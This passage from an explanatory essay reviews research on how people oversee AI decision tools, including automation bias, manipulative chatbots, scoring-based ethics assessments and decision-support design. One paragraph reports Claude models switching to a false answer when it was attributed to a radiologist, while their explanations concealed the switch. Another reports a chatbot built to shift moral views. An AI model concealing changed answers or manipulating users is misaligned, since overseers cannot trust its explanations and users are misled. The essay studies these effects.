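The pathologists with more years in the job relied less on the AI, but experience does not protect people in every study. Roy and colleagues also describe earlier research by Andrey Povyakalo and others on software that marks suspicious areas in mammograms. The software slightly helped the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless tissue, raising the share of cancers they found by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, that share fell by 14.5 points, a loss that an average over all the readers would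 have hidden.

People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in a 2015 study that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, far more often than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high, because they count every trial in which someone did not switch after correct advice. Only about half of the advice was correct, so a rate of 44.4% would mean the cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct suggestions. Since the cadets were good at the task, most of them had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch.

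### Is the pair better than either alone?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more promising.

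The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at telling when to trust the AI.

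An office whose staff are more accurate than the tool can gain from combining the two. If the tool is more accurate, as the formulas in Meehl's studies often were, adding a person will usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and the office needs another reason for human oversight. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so there are probably more tasks now in which the person is less accurate than the tool.

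Sometimes people barely form a judgement of their own. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong, and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who used it were also more confident, even after its errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

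These were puzzles with little at stake, and relying on a source that is usually right can be a sensible way to save effort. But the confidence matters for oversight. A caseworker who adopts the tool's answer and feels certain of it has no reason to look at the payslips again, as they might if they were unsure about the score.

Most experiments are also too short to show what years of using a tool do to people. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. They divide the total effect of a tool at a given time into two parts:

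$$\text{total effect} = \text{immediate effect} + \text{habituation effect}$$

The immediate effect is what the tool does for a first-time user. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes. Suppose a hospital alert raises the share of patients who recover by five percentage points when a doctor first sees it. A year later she has seen so many alerts that she ignores most of them, and the share is seven points lower than it would be if the alert were new to her. The total effect is then a loss of two points, although a one-day trial would have shown a gain of five. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which compares a doctor who loses the tool after long use with one who never had it. If it is negative, long use has made the doctor worse at doing the job alone, and probably at checking the tool as well.

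Replacing the human overseer with a second AI may not help. Roy and colleagues gave four of Anthropic's Claude models X-rays and other medical scans with yes-or-no questions, then added a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the text attributed the false finding to a radiologist, but in only one of 13 when the text attributed it to a software tool. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the disagreement and usually described the wrong answer as visible in the image, so someone who read only the explanations would not have known that the model had changed its answer. The experiment was small, and the two versions of the text differed in more than the stated source.

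### Advice about right and wrong

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes give a plainly wrong answer because everyone else in the room has given it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted his method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The team, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, divided 165 people into four groups. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. The other two heard a robotic voice that they took for an AI, though the experimenters had recorded it in advance. For one of these two groups, the voice added a sentence or two of reasons. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that went against common moral views.

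On the team's scale, where a lower number means more conformity, the group with the actors scored 1.12, the group that heard an AI give reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard an AI give no reasons scored 1.56. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so AI advice with reasons seems to have influenced people about as much as a unanimous group of actors did.

The AI and the actors may have influenced people in different ways. Participants answered aloud and also wrote down an answer privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard an AI give reasons. Many people apparently went along with the actors in public but kept their own opinion, while those who followed the AI's reasons believed what they said. One of them told the interviewers that the AI had made the question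 clearer and that the decision was entirely their own.

But the actors gave no reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI's reasons persuade people more than a person's would. With only about 41 people in each group, it could also have missed a real difference between the actors and the AI. The paper is also unclear about how the team measured conformity. It says the reference answers came from the people who answered alone, but also that the AI's answers were meant to oppose theirs.

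Changing one's mind for a good reason is not a failure of judgement. Eleanor, who stopped eating meat because a friend told her to, would have been better off with reasons. But the experimenters chose the AI's answers first and then wrote reasons to support them. A tool that can produce a plausible principle for any answer gives the doctor something to think about, but this ability is not evidence that the answer is right.

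In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated, on a nine-point scale, how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative whose work was poor. They then discussed four of the acts with the chatbot, which argued for leniency if they had rated an act above five and for a stricter view if they had rated it below five. A second chatbot talked with them about the other four acts without discussing morality.

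Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 straight after it, and then to 6.8 at two weeks. The ratings that it had tried to raise, which only 26 people had, went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations hardly changed. These results support the claim that the effect lasted. Teng and colleagues also say that it grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further change was not statistically significant for either the lowered or the raised ratings.

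Even that needs some caution, because high and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle, so they are a poor check for this drift, although the team reports additional analyses that rule it out. Participants also found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which the team takes as a sign that they did not notice the manipulation, but people can like someone even when they notice that he is trying to persuade them.

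In both experiments, people judged imaginary cases, and their answers affected no one. A doctor deciding about a child's chemotherapy may take more care, but she may also be tired and glad of help. The participants' opinions about punishment changed little and inconsistently, so a change in moral ratings may not change what a person would do.

### When the boss sets the margin

Managers can stop staff from overruling a tool even when the staff can see it is wrong. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The program, which came from UnitedHealth's subsidiary NaviHealth, compared each patient with millions of earlier ones. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the medical news site STAT that managers had told NaviHealth's staff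 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the projection, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

For a projected stay of 20 days, a 3% margin is about 14 hours and a 1% margin is less than five. A case manager who thought a patient needed another week could not have given it to him within either margin. If she was allowed to average over all her patients, she would have had to shorten other patients' stays to make up for his extra week.

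Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota that same month, claiming that it had used the program to override doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was a guide that helped families and care providers plan, and that it did not decide coverage, which depended on Medicare's rules and the patient's plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let those about breach of contract and good faith continue. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

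UnitedHealth's description and STAT's report could both be accurate. A case manager whose job depends on staying within 1% of a guide's estimate formally makes the final decision but has very little influence over it.

### Who takes the blame

When such a system goes wrong, attention usually turns to the last person who touched it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. The term comes from cars, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

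One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. Much of the public discussion was about the serious mistakes they made, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand.

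Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed how the police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put the system into use.

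If STAT's account is right, NaviHealth's case managers were in a similar position. They could lose their jobs for letting a patient stay longer than the program projected, but if they ended care too early, the patient's family would remember them for it.

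## What happens to ethical deliberation when the question becomes a score?

A forecast of how long someone will stay in a nursing home can be checked against the actual number of days. Organisations also put numbers on ethical questions, such as how fair a proposal is or how much harm a system might do, but no later count can show that those numbers were right. A committee that has to score a proposal may examine it more closely than it otherwise would, but it may also stop deliberating once it has a total.

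### How three tools turn answers into scores

Canadian federal departments that want to automate all or part of an administrative decision must fill in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As of May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (what the department does to reduce the risk), worth up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact".

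Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims gets 90 points for risk. That is 53% of 169, which makes it Level III, or "high impact". It stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but one more point takes it past the 80% mark, which reduces its score to 76.5, or 45%, and makes it a Level II system with "moderate impact".

A higher level brings stricter duties, including more human involvement in decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Levels II to IV need a peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish that review, or a plain-language summary, before the system is used. One completed form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning model that helps staff manage old claims awaiting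 recalculation. The model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify the people affected.

The points reflect the judgement of the officials who set them. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Treasury Board staff set each question's points by comparing its importance with that of the others, and adjust the scoring when they add questions. An earlier version, described in the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. In the current version, questions about data carry up to 55 points, while questions about impact, including effects on people's rights, dignity, health and income, carry up to 52. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no other points would score 31% and count as having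 moderate impact. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but a severe effect on people is clearly not enough by itself to put a system in the top levels.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on questions about risk the low score makes the system look safer.

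Software teams using ECCOLA, a method from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, consult 21 cards on topics such as data quality as they work. ECCOLA has no official scoring system, but *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues, 2021) proposes one. Everyone with an interest in the product, including people outside the software team, gets 21 tokens and distributes them among the cards to show which matter most. Later, each person rates from 1 to 5 how well the team has dealt with each card. A chart shows the average as a bubble, coloured green for 4 or more, yellow for 3 to 4 and red for anything lower.

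If five people rate the card on data quality 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, the average is 4.2 and the bubble is green, though the person who gave the 1 may be the only one who has looked at the data. The chart shows disagreement about a card's importance by counting the people whose tokens differ from the median by more than one, but it has no similar measure of disagreement about how well the team has done. Antikainen and his co-authors had not yet tested the model.

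A maturity model grades an organisation's habits and procedures. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the American standards institute NIST. The model contains 60 statements, for example that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias in its systems. For each statement, an evaluator gives a rating of low (one point), medium (two) or high (three) on three criteria: how much of NIST's advice the company covers, how robust its practice is (whether it is regular and properly funded, for instance) and how wide a range of people it consults.

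| Points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A company that checks for bias thoroughly and regularly but consults almost nobody gets seven points, and a company that is middling on thoroughness, regularity and consultation gets six. Both get a score of 3. The evaluator then averages the scores, either by type of activity or by value, such as privacy or fairness.

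Dotan and colleagues expect evaluators to differ widely and do not claim that the scores are objective. They require evaluators to write down the evidence behind each score because a reader can learn little from a number alone about what a company does or lacks. Someone who read the evidence could tell the two companies apart.

### Adding up two proposals

Suppose a benefits agency has two proposals for a tool that ranks claims by urgency. A committee rates each proposal out of 10 on four criteria and gives each criterion a weight.

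| Criterion | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.4 | 9 | 6 |
| Fairness | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Explainability | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |

To get the total, the committee multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results:

$$A = 0.4 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 6 = 6.5$$

$$B = 0.4 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 6 = 6.3$$

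A wins until one member argues that fairness matters more than benefit and the committee swaps those two weights. A's score then falls to 5.9, B's rises to 6.4, and B wins, although nobody has learned anything new about either proposal. If the weights for privacy and explainability stay the same, A wins whenever benefit has a weight above about 0.37, and few people could say whether benefit deserves 0.36 or 0.38.

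Dawes found that the exact weights hardly affect how well a formula predicts. This holds across hundreds of cases because most sensible weights rank them in roughly the same order. But when two close proposals have opposite strengths, as A and B do, the choice of weights can change which one ranks higher.

Adding the ratings also lets a high one make up for a low one. At the original weights, three points of benefit count as much as four points of fairness. If A's benefit rating rose to 10, its fairness rating could drop to 2 and A would still win, by 6.6 to 6.3. The claimants who gain from A may not be the ones it treats unfairly, and nobody has asked those treated unfairly whether they accept the trade-off.

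The committee could reduce this effect by multiplying the ratings, with each one raised to the power of its weight:

$$A = 9^{0.4} \times 3^{0.3} \times 7^{0.2} \times 6^{0.1} \approx 5.9$$

B scores about 6.3 by this method, so it wins even with the original weights. Multiplying penalises a very low rating more heavily than adding does. Whoever chooses the method therefore influences the result, and most people who read the total will never ask how the committee combined the ratings.

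The decimal point makes the totals look more precise than the ratings are. If the committee had given A a 2 for fairness instead of a 3, A's total would have been 6.2 and B would have won. Nobody can rate fairness accurately enough for a one-point difference to mean much.

Some committees set a minimum score for values they are not willing to trade off. If fairness must score at least 4, A is rejected whatever the weights. But the result then depends on one doubtful point. If A scored 4 for fairness instead of 3, it would pass the minimum and win by 6.8 to 6.3.

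### How a total takes over a discussion

People who have seen a number tend to stay close to it, even when it is irrelevant to the question, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German legal professionals threw dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a hypothetical case. The dice were loaded to give a total of either 3 or 9. Those who threw a 3 chose an average sentence of about five months, compared with about eight months for those who threw a 9. A committee that sees a score of 6.5 before it discusses proposal A has more reason to take the number seriously than someone who has thrown dice, so it will probably find the number even harder to put aside.

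The total also changes who has to argue. A member who prefers A can point to its total of 6.5, while a member who prefers B has to explain why the committee should depart from its own method, and may look as if she is bending the rules for a favourite. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen observes that people can easily justify themselves with a metric because its designers made it easy to understand. The member who prefers B may need ten minutes to explain why she thinks A would harm part-time workers.

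Before the committee can add its scores for fairness and privacy, it has to treat both as amounts of the same thing. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this commensuration, which *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) defines as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Few people mind when this is done with prices, but sometimes people object to the comparison itself. Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the land of the Yavapai community at Fort McDowell. Planners tried to weigh the loss of the land against the dam's other effects, and the Yavapai replied that no amount of anything could make up for it. A scoring form cannot record this objection. If someone expresses it with a very low rating, high ratings elsewhere can outweigh hers, and if she refuses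 to give a rating, the total leaves her out.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that distrusted officials turn to strict numerical rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed detailed rules for comparing costs and benefits because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its projects. French state engineers were more secure and could rely more on their own judgement. A numerical rule protects the public from favouritism, but it also lets officials present a choice as the result of a calculation, so nobody has to defend the weights used in it.

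Even doubtful numbers can persuade people. Mennicken and Espeland mention Cicero, who prosecuted a Roman governor for corruption in 70 BC and asked his audience to attend to some tedious tax figures, which were suspect. They add that an index combining several measures is often used far from the people who made it, and looks precise whether or not it is. By the time proposal A reaches a minister, its combined score of 6.5 may be on the first page and its 3 for fairness in an appendix.

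When something depends on a total, people try to improve that total. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. As Nguyen retells their findings, the ranking depended most on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools with other aims, such as serving poor communities nearby, dropped in the ranking and lost donations and applicants. Most of them eventually gave up those aims.

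Ethics scores are open to the same pressure. A Canadian department with 61 mitigation points has a good reason to find one more, and the easiest point to get may not protect anybody. Dotan and colleagues admit that a company could score well on their model while its systems still cause harm, since the model's statements concern the company's procedures and not their results.

### Wanting the score

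A law school dean may chase a ranking while knowing that she would rather do something else, but Nguyen is more concerned about people who come to want the score itself. He calls this value capture, in which a person or group takes on a simplified version of its values from outside, without adapting it, and lets it dominate its reasoning. Before the rankings, students choosing a law school often had to ask themselves what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that they should go to the "best" school and that the ranking showed which one that was.

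Members of a committee can sincerely value fairness and still, in practice, check only whether a proposal's fairness rating is above 4. Nguyen calls this application capture. He also describes how governments responded to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very concerned about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

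Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) compares such metrics with the scores in games. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *The Score*, he thinks keeping score helps players solve problems creatively in a game, but distorts values and makes policies rigid in institutions. The book opens with his own career. According to 99% Invisible's podcast episode *The Score*, nobody told him to care about the rankings of philosophy journals, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He grew so bored with his work that he nearly left philosophy, then decided to ignore the rankings and follow his curiosity.

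He does not think everyone who uses a metric is captured. Someone who wants to feel fitter can count her steps for a few months and then ask whether she feels better. If not, she can stop counting or try something else. She is using the number as a rough guide and can still overrule it. A committee could similarly look back regularly at the proposals it approved and ask whether the scores had picked out the fair ones, but this takes effort, and part of the score's appeal was that it saved effort.

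### What designers thought of the sliders

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit meant to make designers think about ethics while they are still inventing a product. It includes 24 cards, each with a value, some questions and real examples. In the first version, every card also had a slider for rating an idea from 1 to 7. Thirty designers with experience of AI products watched videos of the toolkit and filled in a survey, and 21 objected to the sliders, mostly because the numbers seemed arbitrary. "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" one asked. She said she would spend more time justifying the score and probably skip it.

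The team removed the sliders and the summary report that went with them. Designers now place two values along the sides of a blank chart and discuss where each idea belongs. The team admits that the chart is also a simplification, but intends it to make conflicts between values visible, not to measure them.

The designers had not used the sliders, so the survey shows only that they expected the numbers to distract them. The team later studied 12 designers using the new version, but had no group using sliders for comparison. The participants were also considering early ideas, at a stage when nobody has to choose between finished proposals and a total is of little use. They rated the toolkit on seven-point scales, averaging 6.47 for usefulness and 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. They could evidently express an opinion as a number, so they probably objected to using one for the ethics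 of an idea.

### What scores are good for

If one committee member gives proposal A an 8 for fairness and another gives it a 2, they have to find out why. One may be thinking of the tool's error rates for men and women, and the other of claimants who work irregular hours. Without the ratings, both might have agreed that fairness was important and moved on. But they will only notice the disagreement if they can see each other's ratings before anyone averages them.

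Scores also draw attention to things people would otherwise neglect. Dotan and colleagues cite a survey of what large companies disclosed for 2022. About 76% had made commitments on AI ethics, hired staff for it or spoken about it publicly, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. A company that had to rate itself on each of these would find it hard to overlook the missing log. If it scored well on policies and badly on everything else, an evaluator would have reason to suspect the policies were only for show.

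Fixed criteria also make decisions less arbitrary. They reduce noise, because everyone has to consider the same things, and make it harder for a committee to invent a new requirement when it dislikes an applicant.

Scoring can produce useful records even when the score itself is doubtful. Will Tao, a Canadian immigration lawyer, has criticised the country's impact assessments, but Kaye reports that they are the main public source of information about the systems that sort his clients' applications. In one case, the immigration department also published an analysis of how its system affected different groups. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the system categorised applicants, which the score alone could not have shown.

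The best description of scores working as a prompt comes from a study of the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes how researchers followed the company for 12 months, before and during an audit of whether it kept to its own ethical principles for AI. The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. An outside firm carried out the audit, which took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

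The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, rather than using a checklist with yes-or-no answers. Mökander and Floridi thought the most fruitful moments came when the auditors and the company's experts argued about how to measure a model's properties, because this made them question what they meant by fairness or transparency. They concluded that the main purpose of metrics in such work is to "spark ethical deliberation", inform design and make a system's values visible, not to decide whether the system is ethical.

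Open questions also let people admit ignorance. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee said he didn't know, because an outside partner held the data and he had tried and failed to get it. On the Canadian form, someone in his position would choose the answer with the lowest score.

The study covered a single company, AstraZeneca, which paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, as the paper discloses. The auditors did not test any AI systems, and the researchers did not measure whether the discussions changed any. Discussion was also unusually easy in this audit because no system had to reach a certain score. Even so, preparing for the audit sometimes took so much attention that one employee had to remind themselves and the team that the aim was to do the right thing, not to pass.

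### Scoring first and judging last

Several professions have tried to get the benefits of scoring without letting the total decide. Daniel Kahneman first did so in the 1950s, as a psychologist in the Israeli army. Interviewers were choosing roles for recruits from a general impression, and their predictions were almost useless. He told them to ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, and score each trait before going on to the next. When they complained that he was turning them into robots, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum.

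In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony developed this into the mediating assessments protocol, a procedure for large decisions such as buying a company. The decision-makers first agree on a few separate questions that matter to the decision. Different people then investigate each question, as independently as possible, and rate the answer, preferably by comparison with similar cases. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the ratings are in. The group then considers all the ratings together and decides by judgement, without a formula.

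The committee would see scores of 9, 3, 7, 6 for proposal A and 6, 7, 6, 6 for proposal B, but no totals. It would probably start with the 3, which is the most important score to discuss. Delaying the totals matters because people who form an early opinion tend to interpret later evidence in light of it. But the support for this protocol comes mainly from research on job interviews, and I know of no reason to assume board meetings work in quite the same way.

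Mental health professionals use a similar method to assess the risk that someone will be violent. In structured professional judgement, an assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The best-known list, the HCR-20, has 20 factors, including past violence, present symptoms and future plans. The assessor does not have to add up the ratings, so a man with few of the usual risk factors who has bought a gun and threatened his former wife can still count as high risk. The ratings also help staff plan what to do, since a patient who is dangerous when he drinks needs different help from one who is dangerous when he stops taking his medication.

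The evidence on whether the final judgement helps is mixed. In 2003 Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart studied 100 forensic psychiatric patients after their release and found that assessors' final judgements on the HCR-20 improved on predictions from the summed ratings. But when Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled studies of 118 groups of sexual offenders in 2009, formulas predicted reoffending best, followed by structured judgement and then unstructured judgement. In the few studies where assessors could adjust a formula's score, their adjustments made it less accurate. Stephen Wormith and colleagues found in 2012 that adjustments also reduced accuracy in Ontario, where staff who overrode a risk score usually raised it.

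One possible explanation is that judging a set of ratings is a different task from correcting a finished score. An assessor who is given a score looks for reasons to change it, and she can almost always find one. The studies also covered different offenders and outcomes, so the comparison is rough. But they give little reason to hope that a professional will improve a good prediction simply because she is free to change it. This fits the evidence on broken legs.

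These overrides corrected predictions, though, so researchers could check them against what people later did. Researchers have no such check when a committee prefers B because it gives fairness more weight than the score did. The committee can still be careless or biased, so it needs to give reasons that others can examine.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for, faces both kinds of question. Its analysts estimate how much extra a new treatment costs for each quality-adjusted life year it adds. One such year is equivalent to a year in full health. If a drug costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.4 of these years, it costs £30,000 per year gained. NICE's usual limit was long between £20,000 and £30,000. In December 2025 the British government announced that it would rise to between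 £25,000 and £35,000.

A committee that includes doctors, economists and lay people then discusses the figure and hears from patients and the manufacturer. It considers how uncertain the estimate is and whether any benefits have been left out, and it publishes its reasons. Some of what committees once left to discussion is now part of the calculation. Since 2022, NICE has given health gains extra weight if the disease is severe. With a weight of 1.2, the drug's 0.4 years count as 0.48, and the cost per year gained falls to £25,000. A fixed weight treats patients with equally severe diseases more consistently, but people still had to decide how large it should be.

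In 2015 Helen Dakin and colleagues found that cost per quality-adjusted life year alone correctly predicted 82% of NICE's past decisions. A drug had an even chance of rejection at about £40,000, well above the official range at the time. So the number mattered most, but the committees did not treat the range as a strict cut-off. Their record, like that of the caseworker who agrees with her tool 95 times in 100, can't show how carefully they considered the cases where they followed the number, but their published reasons give outsiders at least some way to find out.

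### When a score informs

A score is most likely to inform a decision if people make the important choices before they know whom those choices will favour. The agency's committee should therefore agree on its criteria, and on any minimum, before it sees proposals A and B. Otherwise, a member who dislikes A can suggest a minimum of 4 for fairness, and one who likes it can suggest 3.

The members should then rate the proposals separately and give a reason for each rating. They should be able to answer "I don't know", and someone should have to follow up each time they do. The members should see how far their ratings differ before they see an average. If they still need a total after discussing the ratings, they should calculate it with several sets of weights. A proposal that wins with every reasonable set is a safe choice, and the committee doesn't need to settle the exact weights. Here the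 winner changes with the weights, so the committee has to decide how much unfairness it will accept for a faster service.

The committee should give reasons whether or not it follows the total. It should also separate predictions from values. If A's 9 for benefit rests on good evidence that it would cut waiting times by three weeks, a member's feeling that it won't is a poor reason to lower the rating. Her view that three weeks are not worth the harm to part-time workers is a value judgement, and the committee should hear it.

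Sometimes there are too many cases to discuss each one, as when an aid agency has to rank forty thousand households. The agency will then have to decide most cases by score, so people have to deliberate when they choose the criteria and weights, and again when they check the results. A committee with only two proposals can discuss both, so it doesn't have this reason to rely on a score. Its minister would learn more from the sentence "Proposal A is faster but treats part-time workers worse" than from a score of 6.5.

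## How can a support tool leave the judging to the person?

A committee can keep its totals hidden until everyone has spoken, but a caseworker using a support tool alone depends on the developer, who decides what she sees first, whether the tool proposes an answer and what she has to write down. Researchers have tested several of these design choices, though mostly on members of the public with little at stake.

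### Judging first

The simplest option is for the person to record her own view before the tool shows its advice. Advice that comes first can anchor her judgement, as the dice did in the German sentencing experiment. Judging first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think a case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to aviation and medicine. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

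Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of holding back an AI's advice with ordinary explanations of that advice. Some participants answered before they saw the advice and could then change their answer, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. People followed wrong advice less often under these conditions than when they got only an explanation. The effect was slight, and the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, points out that overall performance did not improve significantly. Participants also liked these versions least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, so these designs may be least effective for those who most need prompting to think.

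People who judge before seeing an AI's advice tend to stick to their own view. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but radiologists who judged first also relied less on an AI that was more accurate than they were. People who saw the advice first were faster and more confident. In another experiment, participants who answered first were 65% more likely to revise their answers, but the order made no significant difference to their accuracy.

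Judging first also leaves a useful record. If a caseworker writes down her view before seeing the tool's score, the agency can see how often she and the tool agreed independently and how often she changed her mind. Her final decisions alone don't show this. But if she has forty files to clear in a day, she can type "eligible" every time and wait for the score, and then the record doesn't show her own judgement.

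### When explanations raise reliance

Developers often add explanations hoping that people will notice bad reasons. In the research that Le and colleagues review, explanations usually make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, so accuracy rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong. Miller cites research in which people thought they understood explanations that contained no useful information and became too confident in their decisions.

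An explanation that gives reasons for only one answer, such as "Refuse, because income in March was above the limit", gives the caseworker no reason to doubt the March figure. If the screen showed her the payslip instead, including the line for back pay, she could check the figure in seconds.

Whether people check an AI's advice seems to depend a great deal on how much effort checking takes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh this effort against what they might gain from checking. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check.

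A tool can also show its explanation and hide its advice. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found in 2022 that people made better decisions this way and learned more about the task. The explanations in their study pointed fairly directly to the answer, though, and people may ignore an explanation if they can't tell what it is meant to support.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Most tools recommend an answer and then defend it, and Miller thinks the recommendation itself is the problem. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though the names probably influenced the result.

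Miller argues that recommendations fix people's attention on a single answer, which they then accept too readily or dismiss out of distrust. He also argues that recommendations take control away from the user. A doctor who suspects a different disease can find out why the tool recommended its diagnosis, but not what evidence supports hers. Miller thinks cognitive forcing leaves both problems in place, because it only delays the recommendation.

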